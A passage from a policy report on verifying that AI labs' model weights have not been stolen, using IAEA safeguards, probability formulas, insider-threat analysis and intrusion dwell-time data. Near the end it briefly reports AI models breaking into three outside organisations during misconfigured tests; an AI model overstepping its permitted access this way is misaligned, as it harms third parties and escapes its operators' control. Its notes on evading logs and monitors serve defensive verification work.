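The result depends on the assumptions that the checking server runs its code correctly and doesn't leak the weights itself, that the logs are complete and unaltered, and that the attacker can't influence the seeds or predict which answers the server will check. The method doesn't cover other ways the weights could leave the lab, such as an upload from a developer's laptop or the theft of a server.

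An outside verifier could make some of these assumptions safer by drawing the sample and running the checking server itself. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of only 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, though the security team may need many more to tell an attack from noise. But the verifier's server would need a copy of the weights, which could then be stolen from there too. The paper suggests restricting the server's outgoing connection, which is practical because the server only has to report verdicts. The verifier also can't apply the method to last year's answers unless the lab logged the seeds at the time.

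### Signs of an intruder on the machines

In a compromise assessment, examiners search computers for signs of a current or past intruder, such as unfamiliar programs, new accounts or connections to unknown addresses. RAND asks for frequent assessments at level 3 and continuous assessments of every device with access at level 4. At level 3 the lab also keeps a protected reference copy of all software that matters for the security of the weights and checks the working machines against it for differences, which may come from a break-in or a mistake.

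If the examiners find an intruder on a machine that could reach the weights, this shows that a theft was possible but doesn't yet prove that one happened. It also gives the verifier a date from which to check the access and traffic records much more closely.

Finding nothing is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on which machines the examiners searched. RAND recalls that the break-in at LastPass, a company that stores passwords, started with an old flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A search confined to company machines would have missed the starting point. Examiners also can't find much on a computer that the lab has since wiped or replaced. Some parts of a machine are hard to check at all, and RAND names network cards and AI chips as particularly large gaps in hardware auditing. The most capable attackers, who worry governments most, can stay hidden for years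 and use flaws that nobody else knows about. Examiners who look for known signs are least likely to find these attackers.

The lab owns the machines and usually hires the examiners, so the verifier should choose at least some of the machines for the examiners to search. A lab may well object that its disks contain customers' data and algorithmic secrets. A possible compromise, based on the managed access that inspectors use at enrichment plants, is for the examiners to work on the lab's premises and take away only their findings.

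A verifier could also use honeypots, which RAND describes as traps such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to use. If anyone opens the copy, the security team gets an alarm that is hard to explain innocently. Many of RAND's experts think honeypots don't work, and an untouched one is weak evidence that nothing was stolen, since a thief who knew where the real weights were would have no reason to open it. But honeypots are inexpensive, and the verifier could place some that only a few people at the lab know about.

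### The employee who is allowed in

All of these methods work better against outsiders than against insiders. A researcher might load the weights 40 times a year for experiments and, on one of those occasions, also make a copy for someone else. The access log would have 40 accurate entries, each showing the right account, the right machine and an approved project. An examiner who searched the researcher's computer for an intruder wouldn't find one. The log wouldn't reveal the theft because it doesn't record what the researcher did with the weights after loading them.

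A theft by an outsider with a stolen password, or one that management supports, can look much the same. RAND lists access that executives knowingly grant as a separate route to theft, and in that case even the approval forms will be in order.

The lab has to limit what authorised people can do so that a theft no longer looks like ordinary work, because a verifier can't solve this problem just by reading the logs more closely. At level 3, RAND recommends that researchers use the weights only through software that prevents them from reading the whole file, or in an isolated room. Up to 100 people may run their own code with limited output, 50 may work in the isolated room, and 20 may make copies. Each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. Under these rules, an unexplained copy stands out. RAND admits that many existing tools for debugging and for studying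 how models work don't fit these rules, because they give full access to the weights. Where researchers still use such tools, the verifier should treat the access logs as almost no evidence of whether an insider has stolen the weights.

### What the staff know

Since records show so little about insiders, the verifier has to talk to people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, includes interviews and whistleblower programmes among six ways to check whether a state follows rules on large-scale AI development. Both are relatively simple and have precedents, but Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people are in on a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

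Those doubts concern a deliberate violation by the organisation. Staff who are unaware of a theft will honestly deny it, so it is better to ask about what they do know, such as where they have put copies to work faster, which alerts nobody explained, and which security rules everyone ignores. Their answers can reveal unrecorded places for the verifier to examine.

Colleagues may also have noticed something about the thief. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data from their employers. In almost 40% of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour or changes in behaviour before the arrest. That is a good reason to ask colleagues, but in more than 60% of cases nobody noticed anything, or at least nobody mentioned it. The figures also cover only convictions, so they leave out thieves whom nobody ever suspected.

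An employee can help a thief without knowing it. RAND stresses that a foreign intelligence service doesn't have to reveal who it is. It can pose as whatever the employee would sympathise with, or offer money for trying out a new product. Such an employee could honestly answer no to every question about espionage.

The lab also has much control over this evidence, because it decides whom the verifier meets and can punish those who talk. The verifier should choose whom to interview, include some people who have recently left, and see them without their managers. Employees should also have a protected channel for reporting to the verifier, since a report about a senior manager may be ignored if it stays inside the lab. RAND wants employees to know whom they can tell outside the lab in such cases, for example the FBI. Some reports will come from people with a grudge, so the verifier should check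 reports against the records before acting on them.

### Looking for the copy outside the lab

The verifier can also look for a stolen copy of the weights. If a company suddenly offers a model that resembles the lab's, the verifier can use a provenance test to check whether it was derived from the lab's weights.

Checking whether another company's model was copied is easiest if that company has published its weights. Developers normally start training from random numbers, so two separately trained models should not agree parameter by parameter, and close agreement is strong evidence of copying. A thief may have trained the stolen model further or compressed it, so the test has to detect altered copies as well as identical ones. It also has to account for cases where both companies built on the same public model, because their weights will then be similar even though neither stole anything.

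Often the verifier can only question the suspect model and study its answers. Rinberg and colleagues describe a method by Gao, Liang and Guestrin that compares many answers from a service with answers from a reference model, to see whether both could come from the same source. Researchers developed such tests to check whether a provider really serves the model it advertises, so an altered model should fail. But this means that a thief who has altered a stolen model also fails the test and appears innocent. Even honest providers that run the same public model get different results, depending on their software and settings.

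The best accuracy Rinberg and colleagues quote is for a check that uses the seed. Given one compressed and one uncompressed model, it ranks the two correctly more than 99.9% of the time from only 300 tokens. But a thief won't supply the seeds, so this figure doesn't measure how well a test would work on a suspect.

Before relying on any provenance test, a verifier needs to know how often the test links unrelated models and how often it misses a copy that someone has retrained or compressed. If the test wrongly matches 1% of unrelated models and the verifier screens 500 of them, it should expect five false matches. A match based on answers alone could also come from distillation. The verifier should therefore respond to such a match by asking to see the weights or the training records, much as the IAEA raises a tip with the state concerned before drawing conclusions. The company that owns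 the suspect model controls both and can refuse unless the agreement binds it.

None of this helps detect a copy that its holder uses in secret. The leaks of leading Meta and Mistral models that RAND mentions became known because the weights appeared online. An intelligence service that runs a stolen model on its own computers doesn't publish the weights or let outsiders query the model, so investigators have nothing to test. Another government's spies might find out and pass on a tip. Without one, a search of the models on the market can find nothing every year while the stolen copy stays in use.

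## Step 3: calculate what a search that finds nothing proves

How much a failed search proves depends on its detection probability, which is how likely it was to find the thing if the thing was there. The common saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore false as a general rule. Someone who looks into a garage and sees no car has excellent evidence that no car is there, while someone who glances into a forest and sees no lost ring has learned almost nothing about whether the ring is there.

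### The formula

Suppose thieves have copied the weights at 300 of 1,000 labs. A verifier searches all 1,000 with a method that finds 20% of thefts and never raises a false alarm. It finds 60 thefts. It finds nothing at the other 940 labs, but thieves have copied the weights at 240 of them. So a lab with a clean result still has a 26% chance (240 in 940) of having had its weights stolen, down from 30% before the search.

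In general, let p be the probability of theft before the search (the prior) and d the detection probability. The chance that a theft happened and the search missed it is p(1 − d). The chance that no theft happened is 1 − p. These are the only two ways to find nothing, and together they come to 1 − pd. Therefore:

*probability of theft after a search that finds nothing = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)*

With the same prior of 30%, if a search that detects 90% of thefts finds nothing, the probability that the weights were stolen falls to 4%. To lower it to 1%, the search has to detect about 98% of thefts. All these numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the right prior for a real lab. The table shows how much the result depends on the prior.

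| Prior probability of theft | After a clean search with d = 20% | d = 50% | d = 90% | d = 98% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 4% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 26% | 18% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 60% | 55% | 43% | 13% | 3% |

A good search lowered the probability of theft from 30% to 4%, while a poor search lowered it only from 5% to 4%. A verifier who reports only the final probability hides how good the search was. It is better to report d and let readers supply their own prior, because a search that finds nothing multiplies the odds of theft by 1 − d whatever the prior was. Two governments that distrust each other might agree on d even though they will probably never agree on the prior, p.

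The assumption of no false alarms is reasonable if the verifier follows up every alarm until it knows the cause. Otherwise a clean result is weaker evidence that nothing was stolen. At the large reprocessing plant described under Step 1, the theft of 8 kg of plutonium raises the chance of an alarm only from 5% to 6%. If the prior probability of such a theft is 30%, a year without an alarm lowers it only to 29.8%, so a clean result at that plant is almost no evidence against theft.

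### How chances combine

Suppose a secret weapons programme needs six activities, and inspectors have a 20% chance of detecting each one. They miss any one activity with probability 0.8, so they miss all six with probability 0.8⁶, or 26%. They therefore have a 74% chance of catching the programme. *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, a paper by Listner, Canty and colleagues that Listner presented at an IAEA conference in October 2014, uses this product rule to score each route to a bomb.

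If a theft of weights is a single act, such as an employee copying a file to a drive, the chance of detection stays at 20%. An outsider who has to break in, reach the weights and send them out gives the verifier three chances to detect the theft. At 20% for each step, the overall chance of detection is 49%.

The multiplication is valid only if the chances are independent, and often they aren't, because missing one activity makes inspectors more likely to miss the next. Suppose that in half of all secret programmes the state has an informant among the inspectors and hides everything in time, while in the other half inspectors detect each activity with 40% probability. Each activity still has a 20% chance of detection on average, but the chance of catching the programme falls from 74% to 48%. At a lab, an intruder who controls the logging system has the same effect as the informant, because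 the intruder can defeat the login, key and traffic records together, even though they look like three separate checks.

Repeating a search is the extreme case, because if a thief used an unmonitored backup, reading the same logs again won't reveal it. If a verifier treats ten readings as independent 20% chances of detection, the rule gives a detection probability of 89%, which is too high. If the logs cover the routes that thieves take 70% of the time, d can't exceed 70% however often the verifier reads them, and finding nothing can't lower the probability of theft from a prior of 30% to below 11%. The verifier would learn more by searching somewhere the logs don't cover.

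### The thief chooses the route

The verifier's overall detection probability is an average over the possible routes, weighted by how likely thieves are to take each one. Here is an invented example for a lab with a 30% prior:

| Route | Prior probability | Detection probability | Probability that a theft happened and went unnoticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying over the network | 15% | 98% | 0.3% |
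| Theft by an insider | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| A route nobody has thought of | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| All routes | 30% | 56% | 13.3% |

After a search that finds nothing, the probability of theft is 16%. Making the network search perfect would hardly change that. Raising the chance of detecting insiders from 20% to 60% would lower the probability to 12%.

Even this is too optimistic, because it assumes that a fixed share of thieves takes each route. A thief who knows that the verifier watches the network closely will bribe an employee instead. If all thieves do this, the network search is worthless and the result goes back to 26%. When thieves can choose their route, a verifier should judge the search mainly by the route it covers worst.

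Listner and colleagues treat this choice as a game. The state can comply or take one of the routes, and the inspectorate decides which steps to watch. Experts grade every step from 0 to 3 for difficulty, time and cost, and the grades add up to a measure of how unattractive the route is. They keep unattractive routes in the model because a state may prefer one if inspectors neglect it. The solution is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own.

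If false alarms are ignored, their payoffs imply that the state gains from cheating by a route only if the detection probability is below v/(v + b), where v is the value to the state of succeeding on that route and b is the loss it suffers if inspectors catch it. To deter the state, inspectors need a 50% chance of detection if the loss equals the gain, 10% if the loss is nine times the gain, and 91% if it is a tenth of the gain. A foreign intelligence service that steals weights may be close to this last case, because it can deny the theft and expects little punishment. Carlson (2006), in *Experience and Challenges in WMD Treaty Verification*, makes the same point about treaties without the formula, writing that verification deters less if the violator doubts that governments will act on what inspectors find.

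The equilibrium can also require inspectors to choose at random. Suppose a verifier has the budget to search one route a year. A search of the network would detect 90% of thefts made that way, and a search for insiders would detect 30% of thefts by insiders. If the verifier always searches the network, it never catches insiders. To maximize the detection probability it can guarantee whichever route a thief takes, it should search for insiders with 75% probability and the network with 25%. A thief then has a 22.5% chance of being detected on either route. The verifier usually searches where its methods are worse, which will look odd to anyone who judges it by the number of successful searches.

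*A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization* (Ward and Schneider, 2016) uses a game of this kind to divide an inspectorate's limited budget within and between nuclear plants. It gets the detection probabilities by simulating violations at a centrifuge plant. Violations are much easier to simulate at a plant that inspectors know about than at one nobody has found. For secret plants, Listner and colleagues assume that someone can supply the detection probabilities, and then discuss how.

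### How veterinarians calculate absence

Animal health authorities also have to show that something is absent, because a country may want to restrict imports on the ground that it is free of a disease. According to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, the reference method is the scenario tree, which sets out every path from an infected population to a positive or negative test. It gives the probability that the whole system would detect the disease if it were present, and the probability that the country is free of it.

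*Combining information from surveys of several species* (Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues, 2011) applied the method to the fox tapeworm, a parasite that can kill people. Sweden, Finland and Norway had never found it. They required owners to treat dogs against the parasite before bringing them in, and the countries had to document that they were free of it to justify the rule. The calculation starts in January 2000 with a 50% probability that the country is infected. For each year, the paper calculates how likely that year's tests were to find the parasite if it was present, and applies the formula given above. It then adds the risk that the parasite arrives during the next year.

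If a clean search leaves a 4% probability that the weights have been stolen, and the risk of a new theft in the coming year is 10%, the probability that they have ever been stolen rises to 13.6% before the next search begins.

To work out the detection probability, the veterinarians had to decide how common the parasite would be if it were present. They assumed it would infect at least 1% of foxes. As a rough illustration, suppose a country examines 300 foxes with a test that finds 80% of infected animals. The survey has a 91% chance of finding the parasite if 1% of foxes carry it, but only an 11% chance if 0.05% do.

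Sweden examined nearly 3,000 foxes for the parasite in ten years, and Wahlström and colleagues put the probability that the country was free of it in December 2009 at 99%. Hunters and inspectors also checked more than 200,000 wild boars, but this added almost no evidence. They had never seen the parasite's marks and would have recognised an infected boar less than 1% of the time, so even checking 47,000 boars in 2009 gave only about a 3% chance of detecting the parasite. A verifier who reads that a lab's software scanned ten billion log entries should likewise ask how many real thefts the software would have recognised.

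Lowering the starting probability of infection from 50% to 20% did not change the result for 2009, because ten years of searching outweighed it. The assumed share of infected foxes mattered far more. Lowering it from 1% to 0.05% reduced the probability of freedom from infection to 54% for Sweden and 35% for Norway. Finland stayed at 98% because it had other strong evidence. Experienced biologists there had dissected thousands of voles, and that search could miss infection for different reasons than the search of foxes.

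The paper came out on 11 February 2011. Sweden detected the parasite for the first time that same month, according to *A semi-automated magnetic capture probe based DNA extraction and real-time PCR method*. The infected fox had been shot on the west coast in 2010. *Support for targeted sampling of red fox (Vulpes vulpes) feces in Sweden* reports that Sweden then examined another 2,985 foxes and found three infected, each in a different region. That is about 0.1%, a tenth of the rate the survey had assumed.

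This doesn't strictly refute the 99% figure, which was for the end of 2009 and for an infection of at least the assumed size. Wahlström and colleagues had also mentioned that the parasite might already be present at a lower level. But it was in three regions by then, so it probably had not just arrived. The arithmetic was correct, but anyone who remembered only "99% free" was badly misled.

This problem is harder for a verifier of weights. An infection spreads, so the veterinarians could hope that it would reach 1% of foxes, but a thief needs only one copy of the weights and may need access to only one machine. Suppose a lab has 20,000 machines and examiners check 1,000 of them at random with a perfect test. The examiners are almost certain to find a compromised machine if the intruder has spread to 200, but they have only a 5% chance if the intruder stays on one.

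### Where a detection probability for a lab could come from

Veterinarians can measure how good a test is because they can try it on animals known to be infected. In one trial, a laboratory test of fox droppings detected 84% of the infections that a more reliable examination had found. It detected 93% of the infections with many worms but only 40% of those with few.

A verifier could copy this by hiring a team to steal a dummy file the size of the weights, without warning the lab's security staff, and then checking whether the ordinary search discovers the theft. If the search finds all of 20 such thefts, the verifier can say with 95% confidence only that d is above 86%. To support the 98% needed in the first example, the search would have to find about 150 in a row.

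The larger problem is that the hired team can use only methods it knows and routes somebody has already thought of. Such thefts, like the foxes with many worms, may be easier to find than the ones that matter. Staff who learn that tests are under way will also be more alert than usual, and it is hard to imitate an employee who has had legitimate access for years. The measured detection rate will therefore usually be higher than the true rate for the most capable attackers. Planted tests are still the best available source, mainly because the verifier can learn from them that it was wrong.

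Detection probability can also be estimated from past cases. Listner and colleagues would divide the number of violations inspectors detected by the number that took place. In *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, Roberts (2012) reviews what he considers the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity, of which the IAEA detected only North Korea's. That gives a detection probability of 25%, but with only four cases, the statistical uncertainty ranges from about 1% to 81%.

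The result also depends on which cases count. Carlson mentions undeclared experiments in South Korea that showed up in environmental samples, and undeclared work in Egypt that the IAEA found through its own analysis of information. Including these two makes the score three out of six, but they could reasonably be left out because the IAEA's Board did not find either country in non-compliance. Most of the cases also predate the methods inspectors use now.

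Counting would mislead even more at AI labs. The count leaves out any theft that nobody discovers, so the calculated detection rate is too high. A lab that found two thefts and missed ten that nobody else discovered would report that it had detected two out of two.

That leaves expert judgement. Listner and colleagues describe three ways to organise it, and are frank about what is wrong with each:

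- By analogy, experts take the 90% that inspectors can reach at declared plants and assume the same for secret ones if every available measure is in place. With half the measures, they assume 45%. This is simple, but hardly anyone could check whether it is true.
- With Bayes' theorem (the rule behind the formula above), experts estimate how likely each sign would be if a secret plant existed and if it did not. They still need a prior for each state. Giving every state the same one avoids discrimination, but hardly reflects reality.
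- Experts can also estimate the errors in each stage of the inspectorate's own work, from planning and collecting information to processing, analysing and passing it on. If each of the five stages loses the crucial item 10% of the time, the inspectorate misses 41% of what it could have found. Someone still has to estimate the error for each stage.

The tapeworm study also relied on experts for many of its inputs. It gave most of them as lowest, most likely and highest values and ran the calculation 5,000 times to carry the uncertainty through to the result. A verifier can do the same in a simpler form. If its experts can agree only that d lies between 20% and 90%, a lab's 30% prior falls to between 26% and 4%, and the verifier should give the whole range. Even a careful range can be too narrow. The Swedish range ran from 97% to 99.5% because the study treated the share of infected foxes as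 fixed at 1%.

### Why the IAEA relies on judgement

For declared plants, the IAEA sets detection probabilities of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. For undeclared material and activities, its 2014 document says only that the plan for each state describes the necessary work "in more general terms". The IAEA then bases the conclusion on its judgement that nothing it found is a safeguards concern, and it says that absolute assurance is impossible.

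The case against a number is fairly strong. Listner and colleagues explain that people long thought the calculation impossible because a secret plant could be anywhere in a country, and signs of a secret import could be anywhere in the world. Nobody can list all the signs that might reveal either. A published probability for each state would also need a prior, an official estimate of how likely that government is to cheat, which the IAEA's analysis of routes leaves out. The Agency relies on procedure instead. A group of specialists evaluates each state, and the responsible division, a safeguards department committee, and a separate quality review then check the report.

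Critics reply that having a careful procedure doesn't establish how often it works. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that the IAEA had no system for measuring how well it detects undeclared activities. The Arms Control Association's *GAO Calls for IAEA Improvements* reports that officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, urged the Agency to assess whether methods such as environmental sampling are enough to find secret work. The State Department agreed with the auditors in 2006 that clear measures were needed. In 2010, as GAO records, one of the department's officials reported that the Agency had struggled to develop any meaningful ones.

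Targets for how much work to do are easier to write, and the IAEA seems to have moved toward them. *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* expects the targets to specify how often staff carry out particular analyses and visits. Such targets have the same weakness as the example of the 200,000 wild boars. Roberts notes that in all four of his cases, the IAEA appeared to be meeting its formal goals for timely detection while the violations went on.

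Listner and colleagues also object on practical grounds to refusing to estimate d. The IAEA has to divide its budget between declared plants, where it can calculate the benefit of another inspection, and the search for secret ones, where it can't. Any division implies some view of how well the search works, so refusing to estimate d only leaves that view unstated. The Agency appears to accept at least part of this argument, since a research plan from the IAEA (2018) lists the ability to determine detection probabilities among its 15 most important needs.

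The IAEA is right not to publish a single probability that a state is clean, since most of that number would come from the prior and from guesses about d. The critics are right that the Agency should measure what it can. A verifier of AI labs can measure much more than the IAEA can, because it can test detection by staging a theft, which nobody can do with a secret enrichment plant. It could give the parties a tested detection rate for each route where it has one, an expert range where it has only opinions, and no figure for the rest. The rates for individual routes should probably stay confidential, because a thief could use them to choose the route with the lowest detection rate.

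## Step 4: decide how long to evaluate before concluding

If a verifier issued its conclusion the day after searching a lab and finding nothing, it would miss anything that came to light later, such as an intruder noticed by the lab's staff or a confession by a former employee. Waiting longer allows more of the discoverable thefts to surface, but it also leaves governments without the answer they need for longer. The IAEA faces the same choice for every state that brings an Additional Protocol into force, and its waits have ranged from under three years to more than thirteen.

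### What happens before a first broader conclusion

When a Protocol enters into force, the IAEA usually already has years of accounting reports and inspection results from the state's comprehensive agreement. The state then has 180 days to submit its first declaration under the Protocol, which it updates every year. The state evaluation group, the specialists assigned to that country, compares the declaration with all the IAEA's other information about the state.

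Much of the early work is the questions and visits described under Step 2. If a university has published papers on uranium enrichment that the declaration does not mention, the omission may be a clerk's oversight, or the explanation may lead to more questions.

Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues write in *IAEA Safeguards* that the group records its assessment in a State Evaluation Report. After the internal review described under Step 3, a departmental committee recommends a conclusion to the Director General.

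The procedure has no deadline, and the waits differ widely:

| State | Protocol in force | First year with the broader conclusion | Wait to the end of that year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The first two states | After the Board approved the model text in May 1997 | 1999 | Under 3 years |
| South Korea | February 2004 | 2007 | 3 years 10 months |
| Morocco | April 2011 | 2024 | 13 years 8 months |

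The Secretariat reports its conclusions around the middle of the following year, which adds about five months to each wait.

A long wait for the broader conclusion does not indicate suspicion. South Korea had admitted to secretly enriching uranium and separating plutonium, yet it waited ten years less than Morocco. Many other states have also waited a long time. Hibbs and colleagues count 129 states with both agreements in force in 2018, of which 70 had the conclusion and 59 were waiting. Seven years later, the European Union put the numbers at 75 with the conclusion and 63 waiting. A few states may have lost the conclusion in between while others gained it, but most of the 59 have probably waited at least seven years.

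Outsiders can't easily tell why a state remains under evaluation. The state may have an unexplained anomaly or a slow national authority, or it may be a low priority for the Agency. Hibbs and colleagues complain that the IAEA's published documents don't explain in detail how its evaluation groups reach their assessments. A verifier of AI labs could avoid this problem by publishing its minimum waiting period and the conditions a lab has to meet. If a lab then remained under evaluation after the minimum period, readers would at least know that it had not met all the conditions.

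### South Korea's undeclared experiments

South Korea's evaluation included an investigation of real violations. It began in November 1997, when the Agency found two particles of slightly irradiated depleted uranium with plutonium in samples from hot cells at a research reactor in Seoul. Hot cells are shielded chambers in which staff handle highly radioactive material. Nothing that South Korea had declared explained the particles.

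The IAEA was cautious because routine sampling at hot cells was still fairly new, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004). It raised the matter in December 1999, but South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium work. Another set of samples confirmed the result in October 2003, and the IAEA asked again that December. On 31 March 2004, six weeks after its Protocol entered into force, South Korea admitted that scientists had dissolved irradiated uranium fuel in 1982 and tried to separate the plutonium. In 1983 it had told the IAEA that the fuel was an unirradiated assembly it had discarded. The first trace appeared 15 years after the work, and the explanation came more than six years after that.

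A second set of experiments came to light through the Protocol. In December 2002 and April 2003 the Agency asked to visit a laser research centre in Daejeon, and South Korea refused both times. Once the Protocol was in force, South Korea let inspectors in but still maintained that its laser enrichment research used no nuclear material, and it did not let them take samples until it had submitted its first declaration. When it submitted the declaration on 23 August 2004, it admitted that scientists at the centre had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. The government said it had found out only in June.

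If that is true, the duty to declare made the government search its own institutes. Or officials may have known for longer and confessed before inspectors could take samples. The IAEA's report does not establish which happened.

Inspectors arrived a week after the admission and made three visits by early November. A confession needs checking like any other declaration, because a state may admit to something small to hide something larger. The Agency built a computer model of the laser equipment as South Korea described it and found that the reported enrichment levels were consistent with the model. Sample analysis confirmed that the plutonium experiment took place no later than 1982. Inspectors also interviewed scientists, visited the companies that made laser parts, sealed the dismantled equipment and traced where the uranium had come from.

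They found that the August declaration was itself incomplete. South Korea had left out some of its uranium metal production, and the omission came to light only because of the inspections. In October, after the Agency asked about something it had found in open sources, South Korea also described a chemical enrichment experiment from 1979–81.

The laser experiments produced only about 200 milligrams of uranium, enriched to 10% on average and up to 77%. This contained less than a millionth of the uranium-235 in a significant quantity. The irradiated fuel contained about 0.7 grams of plutonium, less than a ten-thousandth of a significant quantity. But enrichment and plutonium separation are the two processes that matter most for making a bomb, and the failures to report them ran from 1982 to 2000. The Director General called this "a matter of serious concern".

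Several questions were still open in November 2004. South Korea said it had made about 154 kg of natural uranium metal, but it had dismantled the laboratories in 1994, so the Agency could not confirm the scale of production. Material that supposedly came from a former coal mine turned out to be depleted uranium, although uranium from ore should not be depleted. South Korean officials also said no operating records of the plutonium experiment remained.

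On 26 November, before it had the answers, the Board said it shared the Director General's concern, but noted the small quantities, the lack of any indication that the experiments had continued, and South Korea's active cooperation, according to the chairman's conclusion (IAEA, 2004). It did not refer South Korea to the Security Council, Reuters reported in *U.N. Nuclear Agency Rebukes South Korea* (Los Angeles Times, 2004).

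Critics thought this too lenient. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) calls it "a free pass" and attributes it partly to South Korean lobbying. It also quotes David Albright, who said that the enrichment had come close to bomb-grade and that someone must have wanted the ability to make weapons. Goldschmidt, in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, asks whether the Board considered South Korea non-compliant and, if so, why it did not report the case. The objection has some force, because South Korea could have broken its agreement even though the small quantities show it was far from a bomb. But a harsh response to a state that had just confessed would give other states a reason not to confess.

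The technical evaluation went on for three more years. The Agency drew the broader conclusion in its report for 2007, and less intensive integrated safeguards began on 1 July 2008, according to *Research on the IAEA State-Level Safeguards Approach in KAERI*, a paper from the institute where the laser experiments had taken place. The conclusion meant that by the end of 2007 the IAEA had no remaining indication that material was missing or undeclared. The press went further. Na (2008) wrote in *IAEA Confirms Korea Uses Atomic Energy Peacefully* that the Agency had confirmed that the country "has not engaged in any questionable nuclear activities", although the IAEA had documented two decades of them.

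A lab that discloses an old theft could go through the same process, but it can't retrieve a stolen copy of its weights, whereas South Korea could put its 200 milligrams of uranium under IAEA seal. The verifier could therefore confirm that the lab had fixed the security flaw and fully disclosed the theft, but it could never conclude that those weights had not been stolen.

### How long intruders stay unnoticed

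A lab verifier could do similar work in its first year or two. It would ask for an initial declaration of all copies and past incidents, giving managers time to search their own records as South Korea's government said it had done. It would then ask questions, visit the lab and follow up on anomalies. An unnoticed theft may still surface after the lab has answered every question, so the verifier needs to estimate how long such thefts usually take to come to light.

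Security companies measure dwell time, the time between an intrusion and its discovery. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the break-ins that this Google-owned company investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. A verifier should not use that figure for weight theft, because many of the cases involve ransomware, where the attackers want the victim to know. Attackers announced themselves in 44% of ransomware cases and 14% of all cases. A thief who wants to run a stolen model in secret has no reason to announce the theft.

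Mandiant's median for espionage is more relevant. It was 122 days, the same as for North Koreans who get remote IT jobs at foreign companies, and an AI lab might also hire such an insider by mistake.

Some spies remain in a network much longer. In 2025 Google described intrusions by hackers linked to China who used BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that let them return to a network at will. They went unnoticed for a mean of 393 days, which a few very long cases may have raised. In the summary *BRICKSTORM*, Larsen, a member of the Google team, lists intellectual property theft as one of the likely aims. The hackers hid in network appliances and in the software that runs virtual machines, where ordinary security tools often don't work. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) adds that such appliances have little storage, so investigators often find few traces even when they know where to look.

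Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days. If a lab with that policy discovers an intruder after 393 days, it has no logs from the first 303 and would not know whether the intruder copied the weights during that time. Mandiant reports that skilled intruders clear logs and disguise changes to files, and it advises companies to immediately send logs to central, long-term storage.

These figures cover only discovered intrusions, so a break-in that began in 2024 and remains undiscovered does not appear in Mandiant's data for 2025. Google expected companies to keep finding traces of BRICKSTORM for at least two years, according to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*. The average may well rise as those cases come in.

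How long a break-in goes undiscovered can depend on when an outsider notices it. Hackers had entered the systems of SolarWinds, an American software company, by September 2019 and later hid malicious code in an update for its customers. The security company FireEye, a customer and victim, discovered the code in December 2020, about 15 months after the break-in. In 34% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, an outsider other than the attacker alerted the victim. A verifier should therefore make sure that it, as well as the lab, receives such warnings directly.

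Linwei Ding, the engineer convicted of taking confidential information from Google, went undetected for longer. US prosecutors say he began uploading files to a personal account in May 2022, and Google discovered the uploads about 19 months later, in December 2023. He was an employee using his own access at one of the world's best-equipped technology companies, so the 122-day median may understate how long thefts by insiders go unnoticed.

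OpenAI's internal communications were breached in 2023, and the public learned of it from a newspaper in 2024. This disclosure delay can be much longer than the dwell time if a company decides not to publish what it knows. A verifier that relied on public reports would have to wait out both delays, so the agreement should require labs to tell the verifier about an intrusion as soon as they discover it.

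Months without an alarm are weak evidence that no weights were stolen if nobody has examined the records. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests, in incidents dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Nobody copied the models in these incidents, but Anthropic noticed the breaches only after an audit, even though it had run the tests itself and had the information.

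### From dwell times to a waiting period

Suppose that half of all discoverable thefts surface within 12 months, and that the rate stays constant, so that half of the remainder surfaces in each further 12 months. After 24 months 75% have surfaced, and after 36 months 87.5%. In general, if half surface within *h* months, the share that has surfaced after *t* months is:

*share surfaced = 1 − 0.5^(t/h)*

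To reach 95%, the verifier has to wait 4.32 times as long as it takes for half to surface, which is about 52 months in this example. The same calculation with the measured dwell times gives:

| Assumption | Time for half to surface | Time for 95% to surface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All break-ins Mandiant investigated in 2025 | 14 days | 2 months |
| Espionage cases | 122 days | 17 months |
| BRICKSTORM (average of 393 days) | about 9 months | 39 months |
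| The example | 12 months | 52 months |

The wait has to start at the end of the period the statement covers, because a theft on 31 December needs as much time to surface as one on 1 January. If thefts are equally likely on every day of the year and half of the discoverable ones surface within 12 months, only 28% of that year's discoverable thefts will have surfaced by 31 December. By the end of May, roughly when the IAEA reports, 46% will have surfaced.

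A constant rate is probably too optimistic. Careless thieves are found early, so those who remain undiscovered are mostly careful ones, and the rate of discovery falls. Suppose half of the thieves are careless, and half of their thefts surface within 4 months, while half of the careful thieves' thefts surface within 48 months. About 52% of all thefts then surface in the first year, almost the same as in the example. But after 52 months the share is only 76%, and it takes more than 13 years to reach 95%. A verifier with one or two years of data could not tell a constant rate from this falling one.

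Some thefts never surface. The next table shows how much waiting alone lowers the probability of theft from a prior of 30%. It uses the formula from Step 3 and again assumes that half of the discoverable thefts surface within 12 months.

| Months without a discovery | Probability of theft if every theft eventually surfaces | If 40% never surface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 18% | 23% |
| 24 | 10% | 19% |
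| 52 | 2% | 16% |
| No limit | 0% | 15% |
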